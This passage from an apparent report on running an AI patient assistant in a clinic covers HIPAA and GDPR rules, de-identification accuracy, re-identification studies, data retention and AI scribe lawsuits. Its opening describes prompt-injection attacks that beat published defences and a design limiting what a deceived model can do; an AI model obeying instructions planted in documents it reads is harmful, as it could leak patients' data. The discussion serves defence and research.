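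Filters and special training have not proved dependable either. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attacks had rarely succeeded in most of the defences' original tests.

A more promising approach limits what a deceived model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted documents but can't call any tools. The surrounding software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before any data leaves the system. The system completed 77% of a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84%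 for an undefended system. None of the tasks was medical, and somebody has to write the policies, which would be laborious in a hospital.

The measures that satisfy the minimum necessary standard also help protect against malicious instructions in documents the assistant reads. If a session is limited to one patient, instructions planted in a letter can't make the assistant retrieve anyone else's chart. A booking tool without a free-text field is also hard to use for leaking a diagnosis.

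### One question about one medicine

Suppose the patient from the earlier example writes again and asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" She takes sertraline, which raises the risk of bleeding when combined with ibuprofen. She is also pregnant, and US regulators advise against ibuprofen from about the twentieth week of pregnancy. Six years ago she had a bleeding ulcer, which appears in a hospital letter but not in her list of diagnoses.

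| What the prompt contains | Data exposed | What the draft could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medication list only | Very little | The pregnancy and the ulcer |
| Medicines, allergies, diagnoses, pregnancy dates, recent kidney tests | Moderate, nearly all of it relevant | The ulcer |
| The same fields, plus a search of her notes for bleeding, ulcers and reactions to painkillers | A few extra passages | Anything the search fails to find |
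| Whole chart | Everything, including old counselling referrals and family conflicts | In principle nothing, though the model may overlook it |

The first version is the most private, but it's dangerous because a safe answer about ibuprofen has to take the pregnancy into account. The minimum necessary standard doesn't require leaving the pregnancy out, since it allows the information the purpose needs. Sharing the whole chart isn't reliably the safest option either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. Current models handle long inputs better, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

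Tests on real patient records are more relevant to clinics. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three tasks using hospital patients' notes: listing imaging procedures, building a timeline of antibiotics and identifying the main diagnoses. Retrieving selected passages worked about as well as supplying the most recent notes, or better. It also worked nearly as well as supplying as much of the record as the model could hold, with far less text. But these results are averages over many questions, and retrieval may still work less well for some patients, such as the one with the ulcer.

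The third row is therefore a sensible default for the clinic. The draft should list which parts of the record the software searched, so that the nurse knows "no ulcer found" applies only to those parts, and the nurse should be able to widen the search with one click. Before launch, the developers can test this choice by running a few hundred past questions with the selected fields and again with the whole chart, then having clinicians compare the drafts. If the whole-chart drafts repeatedly include dangers that are missing from the others, the clinic has a reason to add the missing fields to its protocol. It also has a written justification if it decides that some tasks need the entire record.

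## Removing identifying details before the model sees them

Even a well-chosen set of record extracts usually contains names, dates and phone numbers. The model can draft a reply about sertraline without the patient's identity, so the clinic's software could remove such details before sending the prompt. If it removes enough of them, the text is no longer PHI and HIPAA doesn't require a BAA for it. This is hard to do with doctors' notes because current tools still miss some identifiers.

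### HIPAA's two tests

HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification, which HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains. The first, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. The clinic must remove them for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
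- all parts of dates about a person except the year, and ages over 89;
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. If a note identifies the patient as the town's mayor, deleting her name is not enough, because the staff know who the mayor is. The checklist applies to free text as well as form fields. The seven-word message about sertraline and pregnancy meets the checklist easily once the software detaches the name and record number, but a two-page hospital letter is much harder to strip of identifying details.

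The second method, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the expert considers how easily someone could link the data to a source that names people, applies the agreed methods, tests the result and documents it all. HIPAA does not define "very small" numerically. Since the risk depends on the recipient, an expert might approve the same notes for a locked research server but not for a public website. For an assistant, the expert would presumably assess the whole system, as nobody could review each prompt.

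Neither method guarantees anonymity. HHS acknowledges, in a passage that IntuitionLabs quotes, that both leave "some risk of identification".

### Coded data in Europe

The GDPR distinguishes anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, from pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. Only anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. HIPAA is more lenient about codes. An American clinic may label a de-identified record "Patient 4417" and keep the key, provided it doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or share the means of reversing it. The GDPR would still treat the same record as personal data if a German clinic held it.

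Until 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether coded data was also personal data for a recipient without the key. *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank, settled much of this. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its compensation decision. It replaced their names with random codes and shared some comments with the consultancy Deloitte, according to SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). Only the SRB held the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

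The EU Court of Justice ruled on September 4, 2025 that whether coded data is personal for a recipient depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions match the GDPR's, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

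A model provider that receives coded patient notes from a German clinic, and can't reasonably work out whose they are, may not be handling personal data. The clinic still is, and it must tell patients which provider or type of company receives their data. The clinic would also be wise to keep its processor contract with the provider, since a note that mentions a rare disease and a village may identify someone without the key to the codes.

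### How a redaction pipeline works

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The software detects identifiers. It can search for details the clinic already knows, such as the patient's name and birth date, use patterns to find phone numbers and dates, and run a trained model to find the rest.
2. It replaces each identifier with a placeholder and saves the pairs in a table on the clinic's machines.
3. It sends the altered text to the model provider.
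4. When the answer comes back, it swaps the real details in, and the nurse sees an ordinary draft.

The placeholders have to be consistent. Suppose a note reads, "Maria Lopez came with her sister Ana. Dr Lopez phoned Maria on 10 March." The software should send, "[PATIENT] came with her sister [PERSON_1]. [DOCTOR_1] phoned [PATIENT] on [DATE_1]." If it replaced every "Lopez" with "[PATIENT]", the patient would seem to have phoned herself. The model may garble a placeholder or invent one, so the software should check the reply against its table and hold back any draft that doesn't match. The table is PHI, so the clinic has to protect it like the record.

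Identifying details have to be detected on a system that may lawfully hold the original text. A clinic that asks a hosted language model to remove the names has already sent them to the provider. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) presents an open-source redaction tool that runs on local hardware. A language model can also call it as an MCP tool. This protects later steps, but a hosted model that passes a note to the tool has usually read the note already.

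### What the model loses

Safe Harbor removes the day and month from every date, but medicine depends on dates. One remedy is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same secret number of days, which keeps the intervals between events. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Stanford clinical notes for testing redaction tools, used shifts of 3 to 90 days. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, also shift vague dates, so that a ten-day shift turns "May 2023" into "May/June 2023", for example. When people had already marked the dates and ages, their software mishandled 0.8% of them in hospital notes and 3.0% in primary-care notes, mostly because of unusual formats. When the software also had to find the dates and ages itself, it failed on 3.4% and 6.0%.

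A shifted date could be dangerous for the patient who asked about ibuprofen. If the software moves her due date by 60 days but gives the model today's real date, the model will miscalculate how far along she is. The software must shift today's date by the same amount or, more simply, calculate "22 weeks pregnant" and send that.

Places and family relations can matter too. A town's name might explain a patient's exposure to contaminated water. Safe Harbor lets the clinic keep the word "sister", but a tool that labels everyone "[PERSON]" can leave it unclear which relative had breast cancer. Tools also remove details they should keep. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, "a 54-year-old female" became "a [DATE] female".

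Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, had a physician and a computer scientist review samples of 500 wrong removals per tool. In referral letters to rheumatologists, 89 of the 500 sampled removals by the language model Llama 3.3 changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 67 of those changes as serious. For two older tools used together, ClinicalBERT and Presidio, the figure was 14. But Llama made about 2,400 wrong removals in the letters, compared with about 29,600 for the older pair, so Llama probably did less damage overall.

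Saha and colleagues found that text classifiers performed almost as well on redacted text as on the original. On European human-rights cases, the best classifier scored 0.86 out of 1 both on the original text and when labels such as "[PERSON]" replaced identifiers, and 0.84 when a row of Xs replaced each identifier. Deciding whether a court found a violation is very different from deciding whether a painkiller is safe, so a clinic should run its own test questions with and without redaction.

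### How often a whole note comes out clean

The share of identifiers that a tool finds is its recall. A recall of 99% sounds high, but a note comes out clean only if the tool finds every identifier in it. If a note has *n* identifiers and the tool finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean note is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With 20 identifiers:

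- at 99% recall, 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, so 18 notes in 100 leak something;
- at 99.9% recall, 0.999²⁰ is about 0.98, so 2 notes in 100 do.

A clinic that sends 500 such notes a day would therefore leak an identifier in about ten of them even at 99.9%. Those ten notes are still PHI, so the clinic needs a BAA with the provider anyway.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they usually aren't. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. If 1,000 notes contain 20 identifiers each and the tool misses 1% of the identifiers, it misses 200. Independent misses would affect about 180 notes. If each missed name appears four times in the same note, the misses affect only 50. The formula then overstates the number of leaking notes, but each leak is worse, and the same patients with unusual names may be exposed repeatedly.

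The number of identifiers in a note matters just as much. The 100 children's cancer notes in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) contained an average of 53 identifiers each. With 96% recall, the formula gives an 11% chance of removing every identifier from a note with that many.

### How well current tools find identifiers

Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on those notes, which came from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall balance, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision, the share of removed passages that were identifiers. DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall, 98.3%, but wrongly removed 2,264 passages. Two dedicated tools, OpenMed and Stanford's TiDE, had recall of 80.1% and 75.9%, though TiDE ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses.

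Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so the averages mostly reflect how well a tool finds dates. The four best models found 69% to 99% of places and only 50% to 78% of other unique codes, a category that included pager numbers. Posada and colleagues found a similar gap in their Stanford notes. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B found 97% of dates and 96% of phone numbers, but none of the four language models they tested found more than 66% of locations.

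Many of the misses in Texas were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When these kinds of terms were added to the instructions, Sonnet found 48 of the 61 identifiers it had missed. The models also removed 414 items that human annotators hadn't marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged every one to be a real identifier. After the researchers corrected the annotations on the ten notes with the most disagreements, Sonnet's recall on those notes with the original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Those ten were the worst cases, but published recall figures elsewhere may also be too high because annotators missed identifiers.

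Performance also varies with the kind of text. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared several tools on nursing notes and discharge summaries from one Boston hospital, in which invented details had replaced the real ones.

| Tool | Better result | Worse result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Antwerp hospital notes | 98.9%, same hospital | 87.0%, a primary-care practice | Hellemans and colleagues |
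| Local language model combined with other detectors | 98.9%, nursing notes | 95.3%, discharge summaries | Burkin |
| Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1%, nursing notes | 73.8%, discharge summaries | Burkin |
| Philter, a rule-based tool | 99.4%, discharge summaries | 91.5%, nursing notes | Burkin |
| Small Stanford model, hospital names only | 79%, Stanford notes | 39%, an older public collection | Posada and colleagues |

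The figures in different rows aren't directly comparable, because Hellemans and colleagues counted characters and the others counted whole identifiers. The Stanford/Penn tool did badly on the discharge summaries almost entirely because it missed many of the invented names that Burkin had put into certain blanks. These were blanks where none of the study's automatic rules could work out what had been removed. The tool found 99.3% of the identifiers outside those blanks. Philter had high recall, but only about one in 15 of its removals in the nursing notes was a real identifier.

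The Antwerp result is more worrying for a clinic, because it comes from real notes and the training hospital's own model. The same researchers trained a second model only on invented notes. It did slightly worse at the hospital (96.1%) but better in primary care (90.3%), and changes in the format of names and dates affected it less.

A second check by the same model doesn't reliably help. When Burkin had the local language model review the identifiers it had found, it rejected about a quarter of the real ones. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 multi-step arrangements, and none beat a single pass with good instructions on their combined measure of recall and precision. The clinic would do better to list its own building names, abbreviations and phone formats, then measure recall on a few hundred of its own notes. The software should send nothing if a detector crashes, which is how Burkin's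 works.

### Identifying people from what remains

Even a perfectly redacted note describes one particular person. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to match redacted notes to a database of several thousand heart-failure patients at a New York medical centre. The model still picked the right patient for 9% of the notes after the best of three redaction tools had masked everything it could find. The researchers had favoured notes with many identifying details, and some matches may have relied on details the tool missed.

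In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, also in New York. They redacted the notes with Philter and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to infer six facts about each patient or visit: sex, neighbourhood, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and type of insurance. The model got sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For neighbourhood, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 78.4 with redacted notes and 82.8 with the originals. Using the diagnosis alone gave a score of 58.6.

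The researchers then simulated an attacker who looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the inferred facts and picks one at random. The attack fails if any inference is wrong, and otherwise its chance of success is one divided by the number of people who fit. At best, it identified the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate for an attacker who simply guesses the most common value of each fact (0.0091%).

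### The dispute over Safe Harbor

Jiang and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor can no longer protect patients, because the medical content that makes a note useful can also identify them. They want stricter access controls for riskier data, and for hospitals to tell patients that de-identification reduces the risk of being identified but doesn't eliminate it.

The main reply is that the measured risk depends on what the attacker already knows. In both New York experiments, the attacker had thousands of notes from the same hospital, matched to patients, and a database that included the target patient. At NYU, that database also had to show each patient's type of insurance and when the note was written. Someone with this information has probably already broken into the hospital's records and has little need to identify patients from redacted notes. Jiang and colleagues respond that data breaches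 and voter lists supply plenty of this information, and that a real attacker could use a far stronger model and search the web instead of guessing at random.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. An audit at the University of California, San Francisco, which has de-identified more than 130 million notes with Philter, found no leftover identifiers apart from dates. According to Hellemans and colleagues, the audit estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. But those results don't measure how much an attacker could infer from the medical content. In Washington State, hospital data without names or addresses still listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor. Palacios and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in that data.

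Safe Harbor gives a clinic a clear legal rule, but it measures risk poorly because it ignores who receives the text. A model provider bound by a BAA poses less risk than the general public. But the provider knows which clinic's account sent each prompt, so deleting the clinic's name from the text hides little from it, and a small clinic has few patients the text could describe. Expert Determination can take both facts into account.

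For the ibuprofen question, the clinic can avoid much of the problem because the patient's medicines, allergies and weeks of pregnancy come from structured fields, which the software can send without her name. Only the free-text passages about bleeding and ulcers need a detector. The detector may miss a surname, so the clinic should still have a BAA.

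## Storing conversations, logs and records

When a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant about ibuprofen, copies of the question may be stored for years. The clinic needs some of these copies, but others exist only because a developer didn't change a default setting.

### Where copies of one message end up

The portal saves the message in the clinic's database when the patient presses send. After the nurse replies, the portal usually also files the exchange in the patient's medical record.

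The search index may hold another copy. To search by meaning, the software turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage says. The index normally stores the passage next to its embedding. Deleting only the text doesn't make the index anonymous, because researchers have rebuilt short passages almost word for word from embeddings alone. The clinic should treat embeddings as PHI and delete them along with the text.

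The model provider may hold two more copies, one in its prompt cache of recently processed text and one in its application state. Application state is whatever a feature has to store in order to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation thread. (Providers may also keep prompts to check for misuse, which the next section covers.)

Developers tend to forget the remaining copies. If a request to the provider fails, many logging tools save the whole prompt, including the passage about her ulcer, and some send it to an outside monitoring company, which then needs a BAA. A developer who notices a bad draft may also paste the prompt into an evaluation set, the test questions used to check new versions of the assistant. That copy could outlast all the others, because an evaluation set is most useful when it stays the same. A fictional patient with the same medicines and ulcer would test the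 software just as well.

### How long model providers keep data

The table shows the retention periods that OpenAI and Anthropic documented for their APIs in November 2026. It leaves out copies that OpenAI keeps to check for misuse.

| Data | OpenAI, November 6, 2026 | Anthropic, November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single request and reply | "Chat completions" endpoint: none by default. "Responses" endpoint: at least 30 days by default | None by default, but 30 days for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2 |
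| Conversation held by the provider | Until the customer deletes it | In memory, for up to 1 hour after last use |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Containers for running code | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| Vector stores and evaluation sets | Until the customer deletes them | Not listed |
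| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | In memory, for the cache's set lifetime |

The rows on conversations, files, batches and containers don't apply to a clinic with Anthropic's HIPAA support switched on, because the API blocks those features. OpenAI keeps older hosted threads and vector stores indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and then takes another 30 days to remove them from its servers.

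The storage default in the first row is easy to overlook. A developer who moves the assistant from OpenAI's chat completions endpoint to its responses endpoint starts storing every answer for at least 30 days, unless the request sets the "store" option to false. Zero data retention (ZDR) forces that option to false. A weaker setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps most customer content out of the misuse logs but leaves storage on by default.

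Both companies let ZDR customers use features that store data, and they keep that data for the normal retention period. For example, if the clinic arranges ZDR and a developer later uploads a patient's file, the provider keeps the file. ZDR also has no effect on the clinic's own database and logs.

### What HIPAA's six-year rule covers

HHS's *Am I required to keep the decedent's information for 50 years* explains that HIPAA's Privacy Rule has no retention requirement for medical records, and that a covered entity may destroy them when state or other law allows. People often say, incorrectly, that HIPAA requires clinics to keep medical records for six years.

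The six-year rule applies to compliance paperwork. Under eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, covered entities and business associates must keep their security policies for six years, along with records of any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires them to document. The period runs from the date the document was created or last in effect, whichever is later. If the clinic adopts a policy on the assistant in January 2027 and replaces it in March 2030, it must keep the old version until March 2036. HHS chose six years to match the time limit for imposing civil penalties, according to commentary that Bricker Graydon reprints.

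*HIPAA Records Retention* reports that most state laws require medical records to be kept for six or seven years, though some set no period. It also reports that some organisations keep everything for seven years so that they have only one rule to follow.

Audit logs record who opened what. The Security Rule requires the clinic to record and examine activity in its systems, but it doesn't clearly state whether the raw logs count as documentation that the clinic must keep for six years. A cautious clinic would keep them that long, which is easier to justify if they contain no patient messages.

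### Reasons to keep and reasons to delete

Every stored copy could be stolen, misused or demanded in court. HIPAA rarely forbids deleting extra copies. HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* says that a business associate generally doesn't have to keep health data after its services end.

But deletion can hurt both the patient and the clinic. Suppose the nurse's reply doesn't account for the ulcer, and the patient takes ibuprofen and bleeds. The patient's lawyer will want to know what the draft said, which parts of the record the software searched and what the nurse changed. If the clinic deleted this information after 30 days, it can't show whether the draft included a warning about bleeding. The HIPAA Journal notes that state time limits for lawsuits are often longer than HIPAA's retention periods. Once the clinic can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting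 anything relevant, so its software needs a way to exempt one patient's data from automatic deletion.

A single retention period for everything would therefore be too short for some copies and far too long for others. The clinic might choose something like this:

| Copy | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message and the reply the nurse sent | As long as the rest of the medical record | State law and later care |
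| Draft, with a list of the records searched | Until the time limit for a malpractice suit passes | Shows what the nurse saw and changed |
| Audit log without message text | Six years | Evidence for a HIPAA investigation |
| Error log with prompt text | 14 days | Long enough to fix most faults |
| Search index | As long as the source document | Has no use once the source is gone |
| Fictional test questions | Indefinitely | Describe no real patient |

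The row for drafts is the most debatable. Drafts are a second, less accurate account of the patient's care, and some lawyers would prefer not to have them. A clinic that deletes them should at least follow a written schedule, because deleting them selectively after a complaint would look much worse.

### When a chat or draft becomes part of the record

HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy their "designated record set". For a clinic, this means medical and billing records, plus any other records it uses to make decisions about patients. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the clinic will have 15 days to respond to a request once the November 2026 amendments apply.

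Whether a document qualifies depends on how the clinic uses it, not on whether it is labeled a "draft" or a "log". The patient's message and the nurse's reply almost certainly qualify, since they are part of her care. A draft that the nurse rejected without relying on it probably doesn't. A summary that a doctor read before changing the patient's prescription is more likely to qualify, even if the software saved it only in a chat window and not in the record. The search index adds little, because HIPAA lets a clinic that holds the same information in several places provide it once.

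In 2026, a Washington judge ruled that patients had no right to the audio an AI tool had recorded in the exam room. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes the ruling as one of the first of its kind in the country. The judge treated the audio as administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. That reasoning might also protect rejected drafts, which are a kind of scratch paper. It fits a patient's chat with an assistant less well, because the chat is a communication with the patient. A clinic whose assistant answers patients directly would do well to file the whole exchange in the record from the start.

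### Storage limits and erasure in Europe

HIPAA lets patients ask for corrections to their records but gives them no right to have those records erased. The GDPR includes a right to erasure, with exceptions. It also bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, even if no one asks for deletion.

A German patient who asks her clinic to erase the ibuprofen exchange cannot have it removed from her treatment record. German law requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years after the treatment ends, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that the clinic must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Neither exception helps the clinic justify keeping a full prompt in a six-month-old error log or a real message in a test set.

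The clinic therefore has to be able to find every copy. The simplest method is to attach the same message number to the portal entry, the search passages, the log lines and any file at the provider, so that one command can delete them all. Backups are harder to edit, so many organisations let them expire on schedule and keep a list of deleted items, which the software deletes again if anyone restores a backup. The clinic normally has one month to respond to the patient, so a provider that takes 30 days to clear its servers leaves little time for delays.

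### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A provider's promise to delete data usually has an exception for legal duties. In May 2025, that exception affected millions of people when a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright infringement case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

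OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It applied even to deleted chats. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. So were API requests under ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. If an American asked the free version about sertraline in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate store reserved for its legal obligations.

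The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty under the preservation order as of September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

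In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not hand over the stored data to anyone "at this time". But the publishers were also seeking chat logs through the ordinary exchange of evidence. On January 6, 2026, a district judge upheld orders to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The magistrate judge had reasoned that users were protected well enough because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the logs. In March the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predated its filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

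For a clinic, the case is a good argument for zero data retention, even though HIPAA doesn't require it. If a contract promises deletion after 30 days and a court orders the data kept before then, the court order prevails. A similar order today could cover patient files that a clinic stores with OpenAI.

### AI scribes and consent to record

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts the visit note. The audio may include family arguments and remarks by relatives that a doctor would not write down. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental-health providers increasingly use these tools and that some patients and practitioners are concerned about them.

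HIPAA generally lets a hospital hire an AI scribe company under a business associate agreement (BAA) without asking each patient. But a BAA doesn't satisfy state recording laws. In California, recording a clinical conversation with an AI scribe generally requires everyone's consent, as Becker's Hospital Review notes in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He says that a Sharp clinic used a scribe made by the company Abridge to record his appointment in July 2025, and that he found out only by reading his visit notes. The complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). ArcaMax reports that the complaint cites a state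 law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court counted every visit as a violation, damages for 10,000 recorded visits would come to $50 million. Sharp declined to comment on the case.

Similar lawsuits followed. In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California, also over Abridge (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, November 2026) describes a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law involving Allegheny Health Network and its parent company, Highmark Health. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that Abridge took recordings offsite and used them to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). These are all allegations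 so far.

A central dispute in such cases is whether the scribe company is an outsider listening in or just the hospital's recording device. California courts have disagreed about this for other kinds of software, and some have asked whether the vendor could use the recordings for its own purposes. A non-medical case against the meeting notetaker Otter.ai gives an early indication. In August 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims but let those about real-time interception, third-party eavesdropping and voice data proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

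The design lesson from Sharp is that the recorder should stay off until someone confirms that the patient and anyone else in the room have agreed. The software should log who confirmed it and when, and the visit note should copy its consent statement from that log. If a template or the model supplies the sentence "patient consented to recording", it will appear in the notes of patients nobody asked.

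### What the Security Rule requires of stored data

The Security Rule applies to all electronic PHI, so it covers the error log as much as the medical record. According to HHS, each organisation must choose measures that suit its size, its systems, their cost and the risks. Four requirements matter most for an assistant's stored data:

- **Risk analysis.** The clinic must assess the risks to all the electronic PHI it holds. It must also consider a new evaluation when it adopts new technology, so an analysis from before the assistant existed isn't enough.
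- **Access control.** Only people and software with access rights may reach the data. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, mentions "software programs" explicitly, so the assistant needs defined rights of its own.
- **Audit controls.** The clinic must record activity in its systems and examine those records.
- **Encryption.** This is an "addressable" measure.

Encryption is "addressable", which means the clinic must encrypt stored data if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the clinic must document why and adopt a reasonable alternative that achieves the same purpose, if one exists. Most cloud databases make it easy to encrypt stored data, so a clinic would struggle to justify leaving its chat logs unencrypted.

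An assistant can complicate audit controls by obscuring who did what. If it reads records through a shared service account, the record system's log will show only that "assistant" opened 4,000 charts on Tuesday, and an investigator can learn almost nothing from that. The log should name the user who prompted each search, along with the patient, the time, the documents retrieved, the tools called and the model version. It can refer to the user's message by number instead of copying the text. Someone also has to read the log, or at least set alerts, such as one for a clerk whose questions involve 200 patients in an hour.

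### The stalled revision

HHS proposed a much stricter version of the rule on January 6, 2025, in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It would largely end the "addressable" category and, with limited exceptions, require encryption of stored and transmitted data and multi-factor login. HHS lists other changes that would affect an assistant:

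- an inventory of technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves, with an update at least once a year and after relevant changes;
- a compliance audit every year;
- a yearly written confirmation from each business associate, based on an expert's analysis, that it has the required technical safeguards in place;
- vulnerability scans every six months and a simulated attack every year.

The map would have to show how each prompt reaches the model provider, and it could need redrawing when a connector is added. The yearly confirmation would give the clinic evidence about the provider's safeguards, where now it rarely has more than the promises in the BAA.

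The proposed changes are not in force. HHS has moved the rule from its "final rule stage" list to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) describes a delay to at least July 2027. The association, which represents makers of medical-record software, objects that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. More than 100 health care organisations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden of compliance, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). But the 2024 ransomware attack on the payment company Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health data in US history, has increased pressure for stricter rules. A clinic building an assistant now could reasonably adopt encryption, multi-factor login and the data map, since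 they are useful whatever HHS decides.

### When a log leaks

Suppose a developer copies the assistant's error log to a cloud folder to investigate a fault and accidentally makes the folder public for nine days. The log contains prompts about 1,200 patients.

HIPAA presumes that this is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. The clinic has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who could have received it, whether anyone viewed or took it, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. If the cloud company's access log shows that nobody opened the file, the clinic may not have to notify anyone. Without such a log, the clinic will have trouble proving that nobody opened it. The Privacy Rule text that Bricker Graydon prints requires the clinic to keep enough documentation to meet this burden of proof, and the six-year rule applies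 to that documentation.

Encryption can spare the clinic or a cloud company from having to send a breach notice if the key is safe. Access controls alone can't, because anyone who gets past them can read the data, as ASHA's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards* explains. Encrypting the clinic's disks wouldn't protect the file in the public folder if the cloud service decrypted it for every visitor, and it wouldn't stop a thief who had a nurse's password.

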